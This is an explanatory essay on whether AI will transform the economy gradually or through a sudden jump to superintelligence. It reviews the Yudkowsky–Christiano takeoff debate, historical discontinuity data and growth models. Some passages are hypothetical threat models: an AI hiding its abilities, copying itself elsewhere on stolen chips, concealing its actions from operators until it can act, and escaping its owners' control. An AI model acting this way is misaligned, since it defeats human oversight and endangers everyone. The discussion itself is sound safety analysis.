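# Gradual automation of work and logistics, or a sudden superintelligence: which transition is more plausible

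## The two transition paths and how to tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) could transform the economy by two routes. In incremental automation, machines and software gradually take over tasks at one site and in one trade after another, and many small changes add up to a large one. In the other route, a single AI system pulls far ahead of everything else in a short time and becomes a superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most of the visible change comes afterwards.

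Writers on the subject usually place a milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), between today's systems and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models wrote the first draft of this RAND survey, and the researchers checked and revised it. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) compares superintelligence with large organisations of people instead of single experts. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

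### Two sequences of events

In one possible version of incremental automation, a retailer brings in mobile robots that carry shelves to human pickers. A few years later, robot arms do most of the picking, and the logistics system (the software that decides what to stock, where to keep it, and how and when to move it) places orders without a buyer's approval. A haulier puts driverless lorries on one motorway route between two depots while people still drive the last miles through town, and regulators open further routes as the accident records come in. The factories that supply the retailer automate one assembly station at a time. Each step needs its own budget, its own fitters and often its own permit, and competitors can copy it. After twenty years, goods reach the shops with almost no human labour, through changes too gradual to date to a single year.

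In 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed three milestones that fit this kind of change (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can barely sustain some output without any people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. A warehouse could reach all three milestones before a building site reaches any.

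The sudden path begins when an AI company sets its best model to work on the model's own successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sketched one version in a published chat debate about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The successor is much better at building AI systems, and it rebuilds itself. The excited company gives it ten times the computing time. The next system works out that it should hide its abilities from humans, builds a concealed copy elsewhere on the internet, and runs experiments on stolen chips until it is superintelligent. Yudkowsky offered this as a possibility that nobody has ruled out, and warned against treating it as his one forecast. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that automated researchers could probably fit a human decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year.

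Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a "fast takeoff" view in which physical technology barely improves during the months of software progress, so warehouses look much the same. On this view, the finished system then takes months, weeks or even days to produce technologies that would have taken human researchers centuries.

### Four questions inside the contrast

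These stories give opposite answers to four questions: how fast the change comes, whether it comes with a jump, whether one system leads or many do, and whether digital or physical work is automated first. The answers are grouped this way partly for historical reasons. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a long dispute between a school around the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which expected a gradual rise of AI with many leading actors, and Yudkowsky's institute, which expected a sudden rise with one. But the answers can be combined in other ways, and several serious forecasts do so.

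The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact on the world grows. Sarma and colleagues point out that either can happen quickly without the other. Capabilities may improve rapidly inside laboratories while the economy hardly changes, in which case outsiders see little until a company decides to release something. Or firms may adopt modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes a great deal without any dramatic advance in the laboratory. Both transitions could therefore happen in the same decade, since incremental automation is mostly a claim about impact and sudden superintelligence is mostly a claim about capability.

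A jump in progress differs from fast progress. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure well above the extrapolated trend. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. A 2007 jump in computer chess equalled a little over five years of progress. Much larger jumps are rare, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found ten events in the history of technology that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. The choice of measure matters because the same machine can be on trend for one quantity and far above it for another.

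Progress without jumps can still be very quick. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The comparison illustrates Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast for Open Philanthropy. By Astral Codex Ten's account, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within a year. Under the definition in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, progress is continuous if AI that produces 50% annual growth precedes AI that produces 100%, however short the gap. Continuous progress therefore includes intermediate stages, but they may pass too quickly for people to react.

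The number of leaders depends partly on both earlier answers. A jump favours a single leader, because no rival has anything nearly as good when it happens. But speed alone can have the same effect. Planned Obsolescence proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes in one calendar year. A company six months ahead of its rivals would have a five-year advantage in technology if that figure is 10, and a 100-year advantage if it is 200. A 100-year advantage could well be a decisive lead, meaning one large enough for one actor to overrule all others. Superintelligence also doesn't have to be a single system. One of the four pathways that Leibo and colleagues discuss is a large collective of AI agents, and they think a series of transformative changes across many fields may be a better picture.

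The two paths also differ in the order in which digital and physical work are automated. Davidson's 20% and 100% refer to what AI is intelligent enough to do, so they can include plumbing before there are robots able to fix a pipe. His model leaves out robots that design and build better robots because it was already complicated enough. The "slow takeoff" view in Planned Obsolescence gives physical work a much larger role. AI still improves AI, but the loop gets going only once machines have also automated the whole physical supply chain behind AI, including chip factories. Observers would therefore see changes in the physical world before AI fully automated science. Even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

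Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe another mixed case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, the world should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade, even if AI never improves its own software and computing power stops growing. This would be far faster than the warehouse sequence, but it doesn't involve one machine suddenly pulling away from the rest.

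### Intelligence explosion, takeoff and the output test

The oldest working definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", he wrote, in a passage that Cunningham quotes. His argument left a gap, which the philosopher David Chalmers later filled with the proportionality thesis, the premise that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain in intelligence brought a smaller gain in design ability than the last, successive improvements could dwindle.

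Good's argument also includes no timescale. Later authors added one and narrowed the mechanism. An intelligence explosion now usually means a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, with no new chips. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic distinguishes a "maximalist" version of self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor unaided, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive at a compounding rate. The prosaic version is close to incremental automation, with AI laboratories among the workplaces being automated.

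Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the speed of takeoff by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. A takeoff is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. This scale no longer separates the positions people hold. A decade of algorithmic progress in under a year counts as moderate, as does Davidson's final step from AGI to superintelligence, which takes one to twelve months. The transition of a few years that Planned Obsolescence calls slow is also moderate on this scale.

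Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 based on economic output instead. It classes takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. Other versions of the test use different pairs of intervals, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

With compounding, output that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which takes an output of 100 to 119, then 141, 168 and 200. A one-year doubling requires 100%, and the eight-year and two-year versions require about 9% and 41%. At 3%, the ordinary rate in Christiano's illustration, output takes more than 23 years to double.

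If the growth rate doubled every year, from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% and 160%, output would more than double in the four years before the first one-year doubling began. This would therefore be a slow takeoff, although growth would have gone from a familiar rate to 160% in six years. Annual growth of 3%, then 30%, then 300% would be a fast takeoff. "Slow" is an odd name, because the economist William Nordhaus, in a definition that Cunningham also collects, used the term "singularity" for growth above 20% a year, which is only just more than Christiano's slow case requires.

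Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked whether world output had ever failed the general form of the test by doubling in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or less, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for these periods are thin, so the result is suggestive at best. World output has not failed the test in the better-documented millennia since then, even during the industrial revolution.

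The test can also give a misleading result. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the total and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total growth over the first four years is then about 4%, 12%, 80% and 430%. Christiano's test counts this as a fast takeoff, though the AI curve never jumped. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky goes further. He expects regulation and reluctance to keep AI's economic effects small until a system powerful enough to bypass them arrives, so output stays on its old trend until the world abruptly ends. On that view, any signal from output would come too late to be a useful warning.

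Christiano nonetheless had a good reason for choosing it. He thought he and the other side disagreed mainly about what happens before superintelligence. In a slow takeoff, as he defines it, weaker AI systems have already doubled the world economy and disrupted the world by the time the strongest ones appear, whereas in a fast takeoff the strongest systems appear while the world is still fairly ordinary. This is why he said that slow takeoff means AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner".

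Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because "sooner" assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases. He thinks the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and peaks later. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, leans weakly towards superintelligence arriving sooner in a smooth takeoff, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Planned Obsolescence expects slower takeoff to go with later arrival. Christiano's claim holds if the arrival date is fixed, but it is a conjecture if the date can differ between the two paths. Raemon's preferred terms, "smooth" and "sharp", don't imply which path gets there first.

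### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

In both the laboratory and the warehouse, AI's effect on speed is limited by bottlenecks, which are steps that cannot be sped up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, five of which are spent waiting for a concrete floor to cure or a training run to finish. If AI does the other 95 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 14.5 days, a speed-up of about 7 times. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, the project takes just under 6 days, a speed-up of about 17 times. Even if AI does that work instantly, the five days of waiting remain, so the project can speed up at most 20-fold.

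If a share *p* of the time is fixed and the rest goes *k* times faster, the speed-up is 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*), which never exceeds 1/*p*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The economist Charles Jones makes the related argument that growth accelerates substantially only after automation has removed the vast majority of "weak links".

The ceiling still allows a sudden transition if AI can speed up nearly all of the work. Fitting ten years of research into one is possible only if the share it cannot speed up is below a tenth; at one twentieth, ten years could shrink to six months. People who expect a sudden takeoff also argue that this share could shrink, because a clever enough system might find a method that skips the slow step. Sceptics answer with cases such as the one in Astral Codex Ten of a time traveller who brings the plans of a stealth bomber to ancient Rome and still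 has to wait centuries for coal, oil, steel, aluminium and microchips. If AI could not speed up half of the work, even infinitely fast AI would only double the pace, and a decade's progress would still take five years.

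## Arguments for and against a sudden jump to superintelligence

The share of research that AI can speed up might rise a little every year, or one advance might take it from very little to nearly all. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this online in 2008. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the debate. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had. Gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways, and there was no single day on which Britain industrialised. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers began to build human-like AIs, extra computing power and the AIs' own abilities would make them superintelligent within anything from a few hours to a few years.

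Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploads, human brains copied into computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which counts against the route he predicted but not necessarily against his view of the speed. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he had expected, citing the Go program AlphaGo, the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 and the language model GPT-3. Christiano, who had taken over the gradualist side, told Yudkowsky that predictions based on his view would have been more wrong than right for 2015 to 2020.

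### Weaker versions of a technology

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff will be slow, as defined by his output test. His premises are that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power.

Christiano's reason for believing the second premise is largely financial. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much. That would have bought a weaker AI that could still transform the world and earn enormous profits for six months. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he said he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, because competitors should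 have found the opportunity already.

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise but thinks it is barely informative, because people can always find a precursor afterwards. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he rejects the second premise, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the ideas need not have even 10% of the effect. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew just a bit more slowly than it did.

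Christiano replies that sudden jumps happen where few people have been trying. He attributes AlphaGo's leap to computer Go's move from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He expected AI to attract trillions of dollars before it became dangerous, so the leading projects would already have used up the easy gains. In 2021 he estimated spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year.

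Yudkowsky replied that heavy spending on a field does not guarantee heavy spending on the approach that works. In 1903, the world spent a great deal on vehicles but very little on anything like the Wright Flyer. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for knowable facts that hardly anyone believes yet. If the best route to AGI is a secret, somebody could put a billion dollars into it before anyone else has put in a hundred million. He allowed that AI could turn out like chipmaking, where many firms add small improvements along a route everybody can see, but he denied that this should be the default assumption.

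I think the financial argument is good if superintelligence develops from products that companies already sell, but much weaker if it comes from an odd prototype at the edge of the field. Christiano also named conditions under which he would expect something closer to Yudkowsky's picture. One is that total AI research spending jumps from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year. Another is that people refuse for a time to use AI to speed up AI research, then suddenly change their minds.

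Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether useful precursors would reach the market. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers can design a vaccine in a day and then need years to get permission to sell it, so designing it in an hour would change little. Christiano replied that some governments might block factories, robots, solar panels and mining equipment, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

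### Humans and chimpanzees

The most familiar argument for a jump comes from biology. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about seven million years ago, a short time compared with the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period. Evolution can add only a limited number of genes in seven million years, so the two species still have very similar brains. Yet only humans build anything like a nuclear power station. Some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must therefore make a huge range of new abilities possible, and AI researchers might come across a similar change.

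Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, then the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged correspond to about one year. He calls this comparison very unlikely and forced, and it is hard to see why AI should develop at a speed proportional to that of evolution.

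Yudkowsky's version of the argument doesn't depend on the timescale. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping flint and outwitting each other, but the brains it produced could also do metallurgy and nuclear physics. He infers that in some designs, one small addition brings whole fields of ability at once.

Christiano replies that evolution was hardly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science, so simple changes that would have improved this ability might not appear for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the managers had neglected something obvious. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so they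 should find such improvements early, while each still makes only a small difference.

Human success can also be explained without a leap in individual intelligence. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success to language and other means of thinking as a group. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that animals take billions of learning steps during their lifetimes, but nearly all of what they learn dies with them. Once a species can pass on what it learns, it starts to keep knowledge that every earlier generation lost. AI developers can already copy a trained model and build on it, so they have no equally large loss to prevent.

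Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance because, he says, Christiano gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution and then treats smooth progress as the default without working out what the curve should look like. This criticism seems fair to me. Christiano weakens the evidence for a jump, but he still needs his financial argument as a positive reason to expect smooth progress.

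In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo split the gradualist reply into two claims. He assigned a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If the claims were independent, which Ngo does not say, the probability that both are true would be 15%. But the second claim is very demanding, and the gradualist argument could work without it if developers usually found the important changes before they became very valuable.

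Ngo came to doubt the first claim by asking why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 45% probability to the explanation that supports Christiano's view, that evolution did not directly select for cultural skills. For example, a language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal with a talent for it gains little. He gave 40% to the possibility that culture is not very useful until a species has other abilities, and 15% to the possibility that it is too complex to acquire without them. In either of the last two cases, steady progress in other skills could lead to a sudden gain.

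Ngo uses a result from the researchers Lewis and Laland to show how a small improvement in copying skills gives people far longer to build on each discovery. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) generations, counting the first. That is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%.

His low figure for the second claim reflects how AI researchers work. They dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*, and they leave most of the detailed design to a training process they understand poorly. If they train a system on easily measured tasks and hope its skills carry over to others, they may miss something important for much the same reason evolution did. But Ngo notes that people can fill the gaps in an incomplete AI and so make it useful early, whereas an animal has to manage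 everything itself. The exercise moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. He also thinks Christiano and Yudkowsky are closer to each other than either is to mainstream opinion.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's other main comparison is with nuclear fission. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. If *k* is 0.999, a population of 1,000 neutrons falls to practically nothing after 10,000 generations, but raising *k* by 0.2%, to 1.001, produces a runaway reaction with about 22 million neutrons after the same number of generations.

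Yudkowsky used the comparison to a nuclear chain reaction against Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but thought the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour. Alexander found the comparison confusing because AI has no obvious equivalent of lost neutrons. Any system that can keep improving itself is above the threshold in some sense. The important factor is how long each improvement takes, which depends on the research feedback loop.

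Fission also increases before the reaction can sustain itself. While *k*, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation, is below 1, each neutron supplied from outside starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, including the first. That is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. If human researchers correspond to the outside supply, the output of AI research would rise enormously before AI could sustain progress alone. People would have a clear warning if *k* rose over several years, but very little if one new method took it from 0.9 to above 1 in an afternoon. We therefore can't use the comparison to predict the speed of takeoff unless we know how fast *k* would rise.

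A smooth measure can also hide a jump in what a system is good for. Alexander reports a dispute about perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the scores of successive GPT models on a standard perplexity test mostly continued the earlier trend. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have used the trend to predict the score at which a model would go from a toy to something useful. Christiano offered to make gradualist predictions about any measure Yudkowsky cared about, including jobs done, money earned and benchmark scores. Yudkowsky thinks the most important abilities have no known relation to these trends.

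AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect thresholds to matter less than they seem to. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if its bullets went just over 500 metres a second instead of just under. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The better gun would then sell for far more, so value for money would barely improve even if bullet speed jumped. The atomic bomb may be a real example. It released vastly more energy for its weight than earlier explosives, but was not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

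In the discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer adds that people give too much credit to the physics of the chain reaction, since the bomb also depended on a huge expansion of uranium and plutonium production. Another participant objects that anyone can make a historical jump disappear by choosing the right measure and period. I find the production point persuasive as history but only somewhat reassuring about AI, because the arms makers in AI Impacts' example know where the threshold is and can spend accordingly, whereas AI developers may not.

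An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even when its ability improves gradually. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. A slightly better AI that is certain of hiding everything can act. From outside, its behaviour would seem to have changed completely, and no market would have made that change gradual.

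Replacing people could also cause a sudden jump if their slowness holds up everything else until they are fully replaced. Christiano thinks that by then people will be improving the output only modestly. Yudkowsky replies that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses. Alexander agrees with Christiano about AI research, because in some laboratories interns do much of the work and a brilliant professor solves the remaining problems. He expects the human time needed for each breakthrough to shrink gradually to zero.

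### Unused computing power

A new method could also arrive when there are already enough chips to run it on a vast scale. In Yudkowsky's illustration, developers assemble the parts of a working mind. Unlike evolution, they can then make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster than a human's. The argument holds only if the method works much better than existing ones, its owner can obtain chips quickly, and performance keeps improving as the system grows.

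One argument for a sudden jump is that training an AI system usually takes much more computing power than running it. If one copy needs a ten-thousandth of the cluster that trained it, the cluster can run 10,000 copies the day after training ends.

AI Impacts replies that almost every product takes a lot of work to create and much less to reproduce. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump, because it replaces a slightly worse audio player on each one. Likewise, 10,000 copies of a new AI would replace 10,000 copies of the previous AI. AI Impacts concludes that easy copying can amplify a jump but cannot create one. It accepts that human-level software would spread quickly if someone wrote it while everything else was far worse, but in that case the jump would have happened before the copying began.

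It also argues that if larger systems bring disproportionate gains, developers should already be building the largest ones they can, leaving few chips idle. This argument against a sudden jump becomes stronger as AI companies spend more on chips, but it does not address a jump caused by a method that makes much better use of chips already busy with other work.

Ngo asks whether computing power and new ideas are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing power keeps progress smooth even when ideas arrive irregularly. If they are complements, the later an idea is found, the larger the jump it produces. For example, suppose an old method's performance grows with the square root of computing power and a new method's grows in direct proportion to it. Switching to the new method multiplies performance by 10 at 100 units of computing power (from 10 to 100) and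 by 100 at 10,000 units (from 100 to 10,000).

Ngo tentatively thinks that computing power and new ideas were substitutes when researchers wrote specialist knowledge into their programs, but are now more likely to be complements. If he is right, each year of growth in computing power makes any overlooked idea more disruptive, though such an idea may not exist.

### How often past technologies have jumped

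Alexander complains that both sides can find comparisons to suit them. Yudkowsky prefers the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers, and Christiano prefers ships, chess programs and the industrial revolution. AI Impacts tried to reduce this problem by collecting historical data on technologies that might have advanced suddenly and measuring every advance in years of earlier progress. If a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year until then and now stands at 800, it has gained 100 years of progress in five years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

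The researchers called a discontinuity moderate if it was between 10 and 100 years and large if it was 100 years or more. They called it robust if the new point clearly departed from a well-established trend, which was a matter of judgement. These are some of AI Impacts' results, including some that may not count as robust:

| Advance | Measure | Jump in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Tallest structure ever built | About 10,000 |
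| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 |
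| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | No jump above 10 |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network | Share of images labelled wrongly | No jump above 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | No jump above 10 |

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. Twelve (32%) had a discontinuity that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these. Grace (2020), a summary by one of the researchers, counts 37 trends and mentions five more events that caused robust discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years.

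The 32% is a loose upper limit for technologies in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. However, they examined some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counts 12 of 50 technologies with a "big" discontinuity. To compare this with the AI Impacts figure, it assumes that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

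The results also depend on how one extends the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises. Similarly, someone who already expects AI progress to accelerate will count fewer advances as surprising.

Turning the study into a probability for AI is even harder, because the result depends on whether discontinuities are counted per year or per data point. Each trend averaged 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which implies a chance of about 1% in a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, which implies a chance of about 13% if a measure of AI ability gains ten new data points in a decade. The estimates differ because some historical trends went for centuries with few new entries, while AI developers release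 new systems frequently. Both estimates may be too high, since the researchers chose the trends for their jumps.

AI has been improving so quickly that a sudden gain worth ten years of progress at the recent rate, rather than a century, could be enough to transform the world. Sixteen of the 38 trends (42%) had a robust discontinuity of at least ten years.

Whether a trend has a large discontinuity also seems to depend on what it measures. Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. This supports Christiano, who expects smooth progress in whatever developers are trying to improve. However, the pattern rests on very few cases, and AI might jump first in some ability that nobody was trying to improve.

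Ngo suggests comparing AI with fields that depend on an input whose cost is falling exponentially, such as those that use DNA sequencing. AI Impacts did not single out such fields. When it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, it concluded that no argument it had seen justified expecting a large discontinuity in AI at more than the very low rate for other technologies, but it called this an open question. I think the study is good evidence against assuming a jump, but weak evidence about its exact probability.

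### From a jump to a single winner

AI Impacts says that a decisive lead arguably requires a large discontinuity, although very fast progress might make an ordinary head start decisive. But a large discontinuity doesn't necessarily produce a decisive lead. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, and the United States was the only country that had them for four years after 1945, yet it did not come to overrule every other country.

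If two projects follow the same path and ability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the first project 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the second. A six-month lead makes it about 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every year, 4 times if it doubles every three months and 64 times if it doubles every month. But the lead lasts only until a rival rediscovers, copies, steals or buys the method. If ability doubles every month and the method leaks after two months, the first project is only 4 times as capable instead of 64.

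A project that wanted to keep its lead would need secrecy. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive system will be a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale, so rivals might not know it existed. He also thinks its operators, or the system itself, might hide what it could do. But Christiano argues that secrecy has a financial drawback, because a company that keeps a very valuable system to itself gives up the income from selling it. Once the company starts selling it, rivals know what is possible and can try to imitate it.

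How easily competitors could copy a jump depends on what caused it. If one missing ingredient is enough, an employee could pass it to a competitor in a short conversation, and the competitor could use it on chips it already owns. A system that combines hundreds of small tricks is harder to copy. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaFold 2 was like this, because only DeepMind knew how to put so many pieces together. But Christiano expects a long list of small tricks to produce gradual progress, which would make a jump less likely in the case where copying is hardest. A company can also keep a lead without a jump if copying is slow. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and Intel before it both kept some advantage while competitors invested billions.

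The leader must also turn its advantage into power before others respond. Christiano argues that if an advanced AI could give its owner a decisive lead, an earlier, cheaper AI should have given someone a large military advantage, which they could have used to take the leader's assets. He makes a similar argument about self-improvement, that if one system can reach superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could probably have done it in a month and would have got there first.

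Yudkowsky answers that the earlier system might be unable to do any of this. In his view, the winning AI has improved itself far beyond its predecessors and invented nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules), while the best AI from six months earlier did not get 95% of the way there. He also objects that Christiano imagines owners who can safely use the full power of their systems. If they can't control the AI that pulls ahead, the AI is the single winner, and the company that built it loses along with everyone else.

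## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Comparisons with evolution and nuclear fission leave open whether each improvement in AI would speed up or delay the next one once AI did the research. Economists have studied this question with equations they first wrote for the growth of whole economies. Charles Jones published the central equation in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces its use for AI to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on when automation could make economic growth explosive, and to Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff.

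Davidson's forecast of a takeoff lasting a few years came from a "compute-centric" model, which tied what AI can do to the computing power used to train it. In many later models, the number of chips is fixed and the question is whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. A company can start using improved software almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

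### From human to automated researchers

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by how little computing power a developer needs to train a system to a given standard, so that *A* doubles when the requirement halves. If *L* is the number of researchers, Jones's equation for the pace of improvement is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

where δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. With λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its pace, because some of them chase the same ideas or wait for one another. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, δ*L*^λ*A*^(−β). If β = 1 and the staff stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time *A* doubles. Farming and semiconductors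 have a similar history, in which steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

Now suppose that AI can do all of the research. The number of automated researchers is the computing power for running them, *C*, times the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* × *A*. If a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 automated researchers, they can run 2,000 once the software is twice as efficient. Substituting *C* × *A* for *L* changes the growth rate to δ*C*^λ*A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), because the larger workforce speeds up research while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

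The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. If the first doubling of software quality takes six months, the next ones take:

| λ | β | *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 months | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6 months | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

When *r* is below 1, software keeps improving but ever more slowly. At exactly 1 it grows at a constant rate, and above 1 it accelerates even without extra people or chips. In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 32 months. Hardly anybody expects this to happen literally. Computation has physical limits, so *r* has to fall below 1 eventually, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

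Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β that *A* has after the substitution, called *m* here. Both *r* and *m* pass 1 when λ passes β, but they otherwise differ. In the last row of the table, for example, *r* is 1.5 and *m* is 1.3. Ord also points out that when *A* measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of automated researchers who are no more intelligent than the first ones. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

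### Estimates of r

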